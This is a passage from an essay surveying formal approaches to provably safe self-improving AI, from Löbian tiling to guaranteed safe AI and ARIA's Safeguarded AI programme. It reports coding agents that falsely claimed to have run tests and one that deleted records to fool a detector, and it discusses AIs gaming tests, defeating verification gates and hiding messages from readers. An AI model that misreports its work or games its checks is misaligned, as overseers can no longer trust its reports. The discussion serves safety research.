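An AI can use stronger axioms than its successor. We can extend a formal system T<sub>0</sub> to T<sub>1</sub> by adding the axiom that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true. T<sub>2</sub> adds the same axiom about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An AI that uses T<sub>100</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>99</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>98</sub>. An AI that uses T<sub>0</sub> can't approve any successor this way.

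Adding Con(T) to T is enough if the parent only needs to prove that its successor is safe. Suppose the designers have a world model that a computer can run, and "safe" means that no harm ever occurs in it. As with harmful programs, a consistent T never proves a harmful action safe, so a parent that uses T + Con(T) can approve a successor that uses T. The parent needs the stronger axiom if it must also prove that the successor will achieve something.

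A limited number of generations is less of a problem than it seems. The definition of T<sub>n</sub> for n equal to a trillion fits on one page and allows a trillion changes. The limit also prevents the endless delay in the vaccine example, though the wait could still last a trillion nights. The version that uses T<sub>0</sub> can no longer argue that a later one will place the order, so it places the order itself.

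The more awkward problem is that each AI in the chain must accept weaker axioms than the one before it. On these grounds, an AI can never approve a successor whose axioms are as strong as its own, let alone stronger. If the AI or its designers later found good reasons to adopt a new axiom, the chain would not allow it.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Other researchers gave up certainty and worked with probabilities instead. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz, 2013) showed that a system can have almost complete knowledge of its own probabilities.

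Their system assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about those same probabilities. If it gives a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between a and b. This seems at first to lead to a paradox. Let G be the statement "the system gives G a probability below 50%".

- If G had a probability below 50%, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of G. Its probability would be 100%.
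- If G had a probability above 50%, the system would be certain of that, and so certain that G is false. Its probability would be 0%.
- The only remaining value is exactly 50%. The system is then certain that the probability lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, or within any narrower range around 50%, but uncertain whether it is below 50%.

The paradox disappears because the system's information about its own probabilities is never perfectly precise. But the result only shows that suitable probabilities exist. No program can compute them all, so an actual AI would have to use approximations, and the theorem gives no bound on their errors.

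*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), supplied an algorithm that treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. Every day the algorithm sets new prices, and a growing collection of simple trading programs tries to profit from them. The algorithm chooses prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. One of many consequences is a form of self-trust. Roughly, if the algorithm learned that its later self would give a statement a probability above 90%, it would give the statement about 90% now.

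Logical induction avoids the Löbian obstacle because the algorithm trusts its later beliefs without proving that they are correct. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees concern only the long run. They don't specify how accurate its probabilities are on any particular day, so they are not enough for an AI that must keep the risk of each change below one in 100 billion. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* makes a similar compromise by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

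### Agents with no reason to change

Demski and colleagues returned to tiling in 2025, studying agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results and do not need proofs. They count an agent as trusting its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. They studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it would face.

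In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. The theorem for this version assumes that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it reaches its decisions. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan then produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and afterwards act as if it had. Both plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

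Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because no powerful agent could work out a complete plan in a single calculation. In another version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, it must choose a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it believes that it will probably choose red on the other occasion, it chooses red now. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself. The theorem for this version therefore rests on the assumption that such traps never occur, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They also try narrower assumptions, including one called "Faith in Joint Argmax". Roughly, the agent must expect that leaving its other decision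 to a calculation over both decisions is at least as good as fixing that decision now.

These theorems concern an agent's preferences and have little to do with the risk of mistakes. The formal model assumes that every self-modification is certain to work as intended, so it leaves out the errors that worried Yudkowsky. An agent that is indifferent between two plans may still modify itself. The theorems also hold equally for agents with harmful goals and agents with good ones.

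### From proofs to tests

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving program based on proofs, called a Gödel machine. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own code and the rewards it should collect. One part of the program searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now will bring more expected reward than continuing the search. When it finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber showed that each rewrite is the best available choice relative to the axioms, because the expected reward from continuing the search already accounts for any better rewrites the machine might find later.

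Comparing new code with the old code makes some changes easier to approve. If a new sorting routine gives the same results in half the time, the machine can prove that it will make the same decisions sooner, without proving that those decisions are good. The Löbian obstacle returns when a rewrite changes how the machine uses proofs to choose later actions. The machine then has to estimate the value of decisions whose only justification will be a proof it has not yet seen.

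In 2025 Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, judging that most changes cannot be proven beneficial in practice. Their system began with a single coding agent, built around a language model that stayed the same. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive and had it edit its own code. The new agent then attempted programming tasks, and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

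Some agents falsely claimed to have run tests. The researchers wrote a program to detect these claims and rewarded agents for making fewer of them. One agent then got a perfect score by deleting the records that the program relied on.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, studied this kind of failure mathematically. They use the term "gate" for the program that accepts or rejects a proposed change. In their simplest example, the current version scores 0. The proposed version runs the gate on itself, like the AI that Melo and colleagues constructed to defeat a verifier, and then scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts a change that doesn't improve the score or rejects a change that does.

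Choosing among several proposals does not solve the problem, because the proposing program can include one that scores 0 if the gate chooses it and 1 otherwise, and fill the rest of the list with useless ones. Randomness does not solve it either, because a programmer could turn a random gate that errs with probability at most one third into one that never errs, by trying every possible sequence of coin flips and taking the majority verdict. The paper's main theorems have computer-checked proofs in Lean.

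The impossibility applies only to a gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else. A gate that accepts only changes with a valid proof can reject the self-referential proposal, though it then misses one improvement. A second, slower gate could accept the proposal, because the proposal's behaviour depends only on the first gate's decision.

Moser and colleagues also show that a perfect gate becomes possible if it compares a limited number of proposals by a score that it can compute in limited time, because it can then run all the tests. But this guarantee covers the test score, not the real goal. They constructed a series of changes in which the test score rises every time while the true score falls. A medical AI, for instance, might learn the answer to one more exam question with each change but forget how to treat two diseases that are not on the exam.

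Gumbau Mezquita gives a more extreme example. Version t answers questions 0 to t correctly and every later question wrongly. If the testers add one question per version, so that version t faces exactly questions 0 to t, every version gets a perfect score despite being wrong about almost everything. Nothing suggests that a real AI would develop this way by accident, but an AI that knows the tests could arrange it. The agent that deleted the detector's records did something similar on a small scale.

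### Can anyone predict whether safety will survive?

Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem about self-modification shows that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether a fixed rewriting rule will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The rule turns the code of any program into the code of its next version, whose behaviour may depend only on what the current version does, not on how its code is written. Safety can be any non-trivial property of behaviour that a program which never answers lacks. The rule must leave that silent program unsafe and make at least one safe program unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

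The paper then draws a stronger conclusion, that even if people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. The paper's own example refutes this. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input. The rule produces a next version that copies the current version's answer to input 0 and never answers any other input, so every next version is unsafe. Given a program that is known to be safe, an algorithm that always prints "the next version will be unsafe" is therefore always right. The only difficulty in this example is finding out whether the current version is safe, which the stronger conclusion assumes is already known.

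A different rule does support the conclusion. A program counts as safe if it answers every question and never gives a harmful answer. The rule builds the next version from the current version's answer to question 0, a number k. Like the program used to answer Fox's objection about time limits, the next version replies promptly to every question, but gives a harmful answer to some of them if the kth Turing machine ever halts. A program that always answers k is safe, but its successor is safe only if the kth machine never halts, which no algorithm can predict for every k.

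So there is no general method for predicting the effects of arbitrary changes. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general. A hospital pump with a fixed dose limit is a counterexample. Every night, its designers could replace the AI that chooses the doses. The pump's behaviour would keep changing, but it would never exceed the limit. The proof covers all future versions of the AI because none of them can alter the limit.

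### A gate that no version can change

The same idea works for a system that rewrites almost all of itself. Suppose a small, fixed program, the gate, controls every replacement. It installs a new version only if a checker accepts a proof in T that the version will do no harm while it is running and will not tamper with the gate. Suppose also that the first version meets both conditions. If T is sound and the checker works, each later version meets them too, so by induction every version is safe.

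Löb's theorem does not block this argument, because each proof covers one version until another replaces it, and T never has to prove its own soundness. The people who install the gate assume that T is sound. If a version can establish an action's safety only by proof, the fixed checker can examine that proof too.

This approach loses generality because the gate rejects every safe change for which nobody finds a proof, and the AI can never improve the gate or adopt stronger axioms. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may no longer apply when designers allow only a restricted set of changes, "at the cost of sacrificing some self-improvement capacity", but objects that systems that must attach a proof to each change have no general guarantee that the repeated checks are correct. Soundness of T and of the checker provides that guarantee, although nobody can guarantee that a proof will be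 found for every safe change.

Gumbau Mezquita also warns that a new version may start to act before the check is finished. Making the new version wait prevents this. The paper describes the delay as a loss of availability, but the old version, which has already passed the check, can keep working in the meantime. The delay matters mostly when the old version can't cope with a new emergency.

### Who checks the checker?

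Another proposal is to have a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never produces a guarantee. A supervisor weaker than the AI below it can examine only a limited part of that AI's behaviour, and misses harm elsewhere. A supervisor strong enough to understand the whole AI must itself be a general, self-modifying AI, so no algorithm can determine whether it will remain a good supervisor. Adding more supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because the last AI in any finite chain is unsupervised.

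This is a fair objection to supervisors that judge an AI by sampling its behaviour or that rewrite themselves freely, but a proof checker does neither. It can check the short proof about the heater without anyone watching the heater. It can also be much simpler than the system that wrote the proof. Lean's kernel is a small program with none of Claude's mathematical ability, yet it could check the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof.

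The top of the tower can therefore be a fixed proof checker that people have examined thoroughly. They still have to trust its axioms, its code and the computer it runs on, but none of these changes when the AI does. The AI below can become far more capable than the checker, provided that the AI finds the proofs and people have specified exactly which statement must be proved.

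## Stating friendliness formally: the specification and the world model

A formal statement of friendliness needs a specification of which outcomes are acceptable and a world model of how the system's actions lead to outcomes.

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient at most 10 milligrams of a drug every hour. The specification is that the patient's body never contains more than 100 milligrams. In the world model, the patient starts with none of the drug, and the body removes 10% to 20% of it between doses. If the body contains at most 100 milligrams after one dose, at most 90 remain an hour later, and the next dose brings the total to at most 100. By induction, the amount never exceeds the limit.

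Either input can be wrong. If 80 milligrams is enough to harm a child, the specification is wrong for children. If a patient's damaged kidneys remove only 5% of the drug per hour, the world model is wrong for that patient, and the 14th full dose raises the amount in the body above 100 milligrams.

A simple limit on the size of each dose needs no world model, because it concerns only what the pump does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a world model, people can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not the effects of those outputs.

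### Goertzel and Pitt's objections

In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could supply either the specification or the world model. Moral philosophers had long struggled to formalise human morality. A proof might not hold in every environment, and one that relied on a particular environment would require formalising that environment. The physical world is very complex, however, and physicists have no complete and consistent theory of it. Goertzel and Pitt also expected a proof of friendliness to require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics.

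The objection about mathematics is much weaker now that AI systems can prove theorems as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. But a better prover still needs a statement to prove, so this progress doesn't answer the other two objections.

The complexity of the world and missing facts about it are bigger obstacles than gaps in the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. Quantum gravity, for example, appears to be irrelevant to today's AI systems. But even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on what human cells contain, which scientists have to find out by observation.

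### Narrow properties and friendliness as a whole

Some useful properties are easy to write down. *Provably safe systems* gives the example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably work only in a certain place or until a certain date. An engineer can define a password, a location or a date without settling any question of ethics.

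"Never harm anyone" is much harder to define. People disagree about whether some events count as harm, and harm can also depend on what would have happened otherwise. Surgery might reduce a patient's chance of dying from 10% to 3%, but a specification that forbids every action that could kill the patient would forbid the operation. A better specification forbids only actions that make death more likely than doing nothing would. To apply this rule, a verifier needs a world model that predicts both risks.

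Designers may want to replace harm with a measurable substitute. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that this substitute may track harm well in normal situations but fail once an AI system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For instance, an AI that has to minimise the pain patients report could keep them all unconscious. More capable systems may therefore need more accurate specifications.

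Another problem with learning the specification from people's behaviour is that different preferences can produce the same behaviour. Someone who eats salad every day may love salad or may want to lose weight. Both explanations fit this habit, but they differ on whether the person would want a slimming pill from an AI. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data of most kinds cannot single out one set of preferences.

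A more cautious approach is to write a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as the AI having no incentive to influence the outside world. This would rule out a great deal of harm, but an AI that met the condition couldn't do most of what people would build it to do.

### Definitions based on extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's best-known attempt to define friendliness as a whole is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he proposed in 2004. Goertzel and Pitt summarise it roughly as the values that all people would share when at their best. In their example, Bob Jones often strongly wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent, so killing Martians would not be part of his contribution to CEV.

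To use this informal idea in a proof, someone would have to turn it into a mathematical function, which would involve at least these choices.

- Whose values count, and how does the AI find out what they are?
- Which changes make a person better, and how far should the AI extrapolate them? Bob might give up violence after a year of reflection and return to it after ten.
- Which of a person's wishes should prevail when they conflict, or when a wish for today conflicts with one for the next decade?
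- What happens if people still disagree when they are all at their best?

Goertzel's own alternative, coherent aggregated volition, avoids extrapolation. The aim is to find a compact, consistent set of values close to those people hold now. Killing Martians is excluded because few people want it, whatever Bob aspires to. This removes the second question, but the method would keep a cruel value if enough people held it. It also needs a rule for trading compactness against closeness, because a shorter list of values leaves out more of what people care about.

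Goertzel and Pitt later preferred the name coherent blended volition, because readers had taken the earlier term to mean an average. A blend combines the most essential elements of different views, and the people who hold those views must agree to some extent that it includes enough of their own. Part of the definition therefore depends on a negotiation, and nobody can start the proof until it produces a result.

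They also cite arguments that human values are too complex for any compact set of logical rules. A specification could be long, as a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be, but its length matters much more than a proof's because no checker can confirm that it captures what people value, so people have to understand it themselves.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts: a world model, a specification and a verifier. They do not try to solve the whole problem of friendliness. In these designs, a powerful AI proposes an output, and the verifier must approve it before it can affect the world. This resembles an output filter that also predicts consequences.

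The statement to be proved has roughly this form: *for every model m in the set M, the probability that the system A causes an outcome forbidden by S is at most p.* The specification consists of S and p, which society should ideally choose through public deliberation. M is the world model.

M can contain many models because nobody knows exactly how the world works. The models can include probabilities where people know them, and otherwise list the possibilities, all of which the verifier then has to check. For example, the pump's world model allows the body to remove the drug at any rate from 10% to 20%, and allows that rate to change every hour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in the same way, since an accurate model of a person would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

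The system must be able to satisfy the specification completely. It can do this with "keep the patient's temperature below 38 degrees", but not with "make the patient as healthy as possible". An unlimited goal always gives the system a reason to do more, including things nobody thought to forbid.

The verifier may produce a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or a weaker kind of assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models run from level 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. Some of the levels are listed below.

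| Part | Low level | Intermediate level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 1: the intuitions of a group of human judges | 3: handwritten formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
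| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A specification at level 7 would be a complete definition of friendliness. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require one, but they consider a verifier of at least level 8 necessary for a strong guarantee. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left unchecked. At level 9, it gives a bound on the probability of failure, and this bound is certain to be correct relative to the world model. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people can understand a checker of a few hundred lines without understanding the proof.

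A high level in one part cannot make up for a low level in another. A flawless proof about the pump is little use to a patient whose kidneys work differently from those in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. Suppose a plan is provably safe for n steps in the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For 1,000 steps, this bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The value of ε comes from evidence about the model, so no proof can be more reliable than that evidence.

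They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a simpler backup system takes over and brings the system to a safe state. This works only if a safe state can still be reached, just as the car must always keep enough distance to brake.

### Hardware that runs only proven code

In *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building the verifier into the world's hardware. They started from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a certain specification. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program, even if the author is a hostile superintelligence.

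Tegmark and Omohundro wanted chips, robots, drones and laboratory machines to work this way. Rules built into secure hardware would control what each device may do, and higher rules would control who may change those rules, for example by requiring a vote. A rule at the highest level might encode basic human values. It would need a definition of friendliness that no one has yet produced, but the lower rules would not.

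People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. The AI could write both the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that a neural network would usually learn how to do a task and other tools would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code, because the inner workings of large networks are too messy to verify easily.

Tegmark described a small example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and produced a Python program that did the same. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. Addition is an unusually convenient task because everyone agrees on the right answer.

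### Does a missing proof imply a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find. They based this on Gödel's completeness theorem and on the fact that even the largest computers have only finitely many states.

The argument is correct for a safe computer with finite memory and no outside input, because a record of its run up to the first repeated state proves that it is safe. But an AI system that acts in the world also depends on its surroundings, which the axioms only partly describe. If the axioms do not prove that the system is safe, the completeness theorem implies that a violation occurs in some structure that fits them, which need not be the real world.

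For example, suppose the pump's world model stated only that the body removes between 5% and 20% of the drug per hour. The limit of 100 milligrams could not then be proven, because a patient who removes 5% fits the axioms and exceeds the limit. Yet the pump might be safe for every real patient in the hospital because they all remove at least 10%, in which case the proof would be missing only because the world model was too weak.

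Tegmark and Omohundro's practical advice does not depend on the mistake. When a proof fails, they advise engineers to look for the imaginary case that breaks it and ask whether it could really happen. An attacker may be able to make it happen, for instance by giving the patient a second drug that slows the kidneys.

### A DNA synthesis machine

A DNA synthesis machine receives a sequence of letters and builds the corresponding molecule. People would like a proof that it will never make a dangerous pathogen. Several formal statements could express this wish, and they differ greatly in what they require.

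| Specification | What people must define | What they must model | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only approved sequences | The approved list | The machine | Nobody can use the machine to make an unapproved sequence |
| The machine never makes certain known pathogens | The list of pathogens, and how close a match counts | The machine | Nobody can use the machine to make a listed pathogen or a close match |
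| The machine makes only sequences with an acceptably low risk of harm | Harm, and the acceptable risk | The machine, the human body and how people might use the DNA | The risk from every sequence stays below the limit, if the model is right |

With an approved list, the proof is almost the same as for an output filter. A small program compares each requested sequence with the list and refuses any that is not on it. The machine makes only approved sequences, as long as it builds exactly the sequence it receives and nobody can bypass the program. Biology matters only when experts decide which sequences to put on the list.

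Researchers would have to wait for approval whenever they wanted a new sequence. The proof would also not cover what people do with the DNA afterwards, such as joining approved pieces into a sequence not on the list.

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) by Nora Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple, Omohundro explained that he and Tegmark had an approved list in mind. A biosafety board might draw up the list, and the proof would only have to show that a rogue AI could not get around it. However, *Provably safe systems* also described AI for biochemical design that would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". An approved list doesn't fulfil that much stronger promise.

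In the more ambitious version, which Dalrymple and colleagues include among their examples, an AI would verify that each sequence's "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". The world model would have to describe how molecular structures cause disease. Most of the argument over guaranteed safe AI is about claims of this kind.

### Dickson's critique

The most detailed objections are in Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argued that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered two billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time, and it modeled an especially simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

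Even a perfect simulation would need data about the body's initial state. In 2024, after years of work, scientists at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and at that rate a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson complained that Dalrymple and colleagues had mentioned this problem only in a footnote and had not explained how to overcome it.

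Dickson also compared the proposals with existing uses of formal verification. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that its landing software would not fail because of bugs in the code, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

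Dickson stressed that when engineers calculate how likely a bridge is to collapse or a drone to crash, the result is an estimate, often based on past failures, and not a guarantee. For a DNA machine, an estimate that it will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less valuable than a proof that it never will. Dickson knew of no engineered system in the physical world that came with such a proof.

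AI might help with all this, but Dickson expected it to help more with finding proofs than with modelling the world or collecting data. Recent AI proofs in pure mathematics have confirmed that AI can help find proofs, but they required no data about the physical world, such as measurements of human cells. Dickson also predicted that AI would not help enough with modelling until it was superintelligent, which is much harder to assess.

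A final objection is that even with a perfect specification and world model, nobody can easily confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of them.

### Bounds instead of exact predictions

Ammann replied that a world model only has to allow for everything that might happen, not predict exactly what will. The pump's proof, for example, needs only a range for how much of the drug the body removes in any particular hour. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, which means it includes every real possibility and perhaps some that never occur. It also needs much less data about initial conditions than an exact simulation does.

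For viruses, Ammann suggested modelling only whether they can enter human cells. Scientists would model how each protein that the virus encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, using a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells, but these false alarms would not make the guarantee unsound.

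This is a far smaller task than simulating a body for years, so Dickson was wrong to treat a full simulation as the only way to get a guarantee. But it is still very hard, because the model would need a reliable bound on how any possible viral protein behaves, and one missed interaction would invalidate the proof. The proof would also not cover other dangers, such as toxins and crop diseases. Ammann said the wider plan built on this idea, which includes a store of antibodies against each potential threat, was too hard for the capabilities of the time.

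The AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds was far more pessimistic. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compared proving DNA safe to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He said that scientists do not know the function of about 40% of human RNA, and that the calculations would require quantum chemistry.

A sound model is easy to build if it does not also have to be useful. An engineer could let the pump's world model include every removal rate from 0% to 100%, so that every patient would fit it. But in the worst case the body would remove nothing, the amount would rise by 10 milligrams every hour, and the 11th full dose would exceed the limit. The only treatment anyone could prove safe would be one that stopped. In biology, it is hard to find bounds that are wide enough to be true but still allow a useful treatment to be proved safe.

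Omohundro's answer to the complexity of the world was that engineers routinely design things so that simple models apply. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that keep a chip's behaviour predictable. The history of bridges supports this. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

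But engineers developed those rules for designers who want their bridges to stand. An AI that wanted a bridge to fall could search for a design that follows every rule and collapses anyway. A proof that the design follows the rules would be correct, but following the rules would no longer be good evidence of safety. To protect against a hostile AI, the rules have to cover every way a bridge can fail.

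### Two meanings of "guarantee"

Part of the dispute is about words, because the same result can accurately be called a guarantee or an estimate. Suppose medical studies show that at most one patient in 1,000 removes less than 10% of the drug per hour. Engineers can then prove that, for a randomly chosen patient, the chance of exceeding 100 milligrams is at most 0.1%. Ammann would count this as a guarantee, because the conclusion follows with certainty from the world model. In Dickson's terms it is an estimate, because the figure of one in 1,000 comes from studies of real patients.

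Dickson thought the advocates were promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, a researcher in formal verification who later joined Dalrymple's programme, objected that a specification may itself include a probability of harm. Ammann also wrote that guaranteed safe AI does not promise "100% safety". These replies are a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly allows for bounds on probability, but they are less convincing for Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote of a "guaranteed solution to the control problem" and of things that an AI provably cannot do.

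Even when people agree on what the word means, they disagree about where models can be both sound and useful. Ammann considers the approach suitable for power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. She does not recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on individual people's choices. The approach is also not meant for an AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles, since no existing world model would cover them.

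One way to limit what an AI can do to the people who read its answers is to ask only questions with a single correct answer. If the AI must list the prime factors of a number in ascending order, it cannot hide a message in its choice of wording. Ammann pointed out that it can then only give the right answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter noted that the time it takes to answer could still carry a message. The method also excludes most of what people want from AI, such as advice or a design for a building, because these requests have many acceptable answers.

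In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is necessary. He called the approach "vaporware", software that is announced but never delivered, and said he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair so soon after the proposal was published.

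The complaint about scope is justified if the goal is to prove friendliness. Ammann's goal is more modest. If water systems and power grids had no exploitable bugs, a hostile AI could do less damage, even if no one had proved anything about the AI itself. This is a good reason to verify infrastructure, but doing so would protect people from unfriendly systems without proving that any system is friendly.

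### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It belonged to a research area that Dalrymple, the programme's first director, had set out in November 2023. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* predicted that people could eventually build auditable models of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. Such a world model would be broad enough to cover friendliness as a whole, but it would not define flourishing.

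The programme began in mid-2024 with three parts. One would develop mathematical tools for world models, specifications and proofs, another would train AI systems to use those tools, and the third would apply the results to real problems. The original aim was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks its outputs, and so to build agreement that such AI should operate only behind one.

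ARIA's list of *Funded projects* includes theoretical work on certifying AI agents, on the behaviour of learning systems and on a logic for verifying machine learning. The University of Oxford (2025) announced one of the applied projects in April 2025. Its researchers planned to use PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic models, to obtain numerical guarantees for AI that analyses business processes. Another team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

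The first big change came in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled the main phase of the AI training work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably have found no applicant worth funding. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools.

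In 2026 ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, although existing projects continued. It had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Ammann took over as director.

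The revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* (2026), appeared in May. It gave a technical reason for the change and also a political one, which was that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in time. The programme would now focus on making society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software and hardware much faster than people can. It is due to end in 2027.

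In August 2026 ARIA moved the whole research area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. This was mainly a reorganisation. The notice on Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) says that the area's full remit continues and no active funding was affected.

The cybersecurity part was still open to applications in the autumn and offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. By early December, ARIA was backing eight such projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

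The programme has therefore produced theory, models and tools that are still under development, but ARIA has not reported a gatekeeper that controls a physical system in everyday use. Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration is still unanswered. ARIA's change of course brought the programme closer to Dickson's recommendation to use formal verification mainly on code. The change does not prove Dickson right, since ARIA did not say it was made because world models were too hard to build.

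Software is a sensible place to start because its world model can be small. Dalrymple suggested a firewall as a first demonstration. It handles messages in a known digital format, and engineers can state precisely which ones it should block. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had shown a decade earlier that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure, but the work took a lot of expert labour. AI may now greatly reduce that labour.

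As AI takes over the search for proofs, mistakes in the specifications and assumptions become a larger share of what can go wrong. Ammann wants tools that help people find such mistakes, for example by showing them surprising cases that a draft specification would permit. The programme also funds research on how people with different interests can agree on acceptable risks. A few engineers and their customers may be able to settle this for a firewall, but a specification of friendliness would need the consent of far more people, many of whom disagree about what is good for them.

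## What proofs about trained neural networks cost

Even with an agreed specification, someone has to prove that the actual system satisfies it. The most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts automatically. No programmer chose the weights, so no design document explains why the network should be safe.

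The safety of a network of fixed size is decidable because the network has only finitely many inputs, but trying them all would usually take far too long. Suppose a language model accepts prompts of 10 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10<sup>47</sup> such prompts, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 10<sup>30</sup> years. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model has to try every input in the worst case. Practical verifiers instead use the weights to analyze many inputs at once.

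### Bounding neurons and splitting cases

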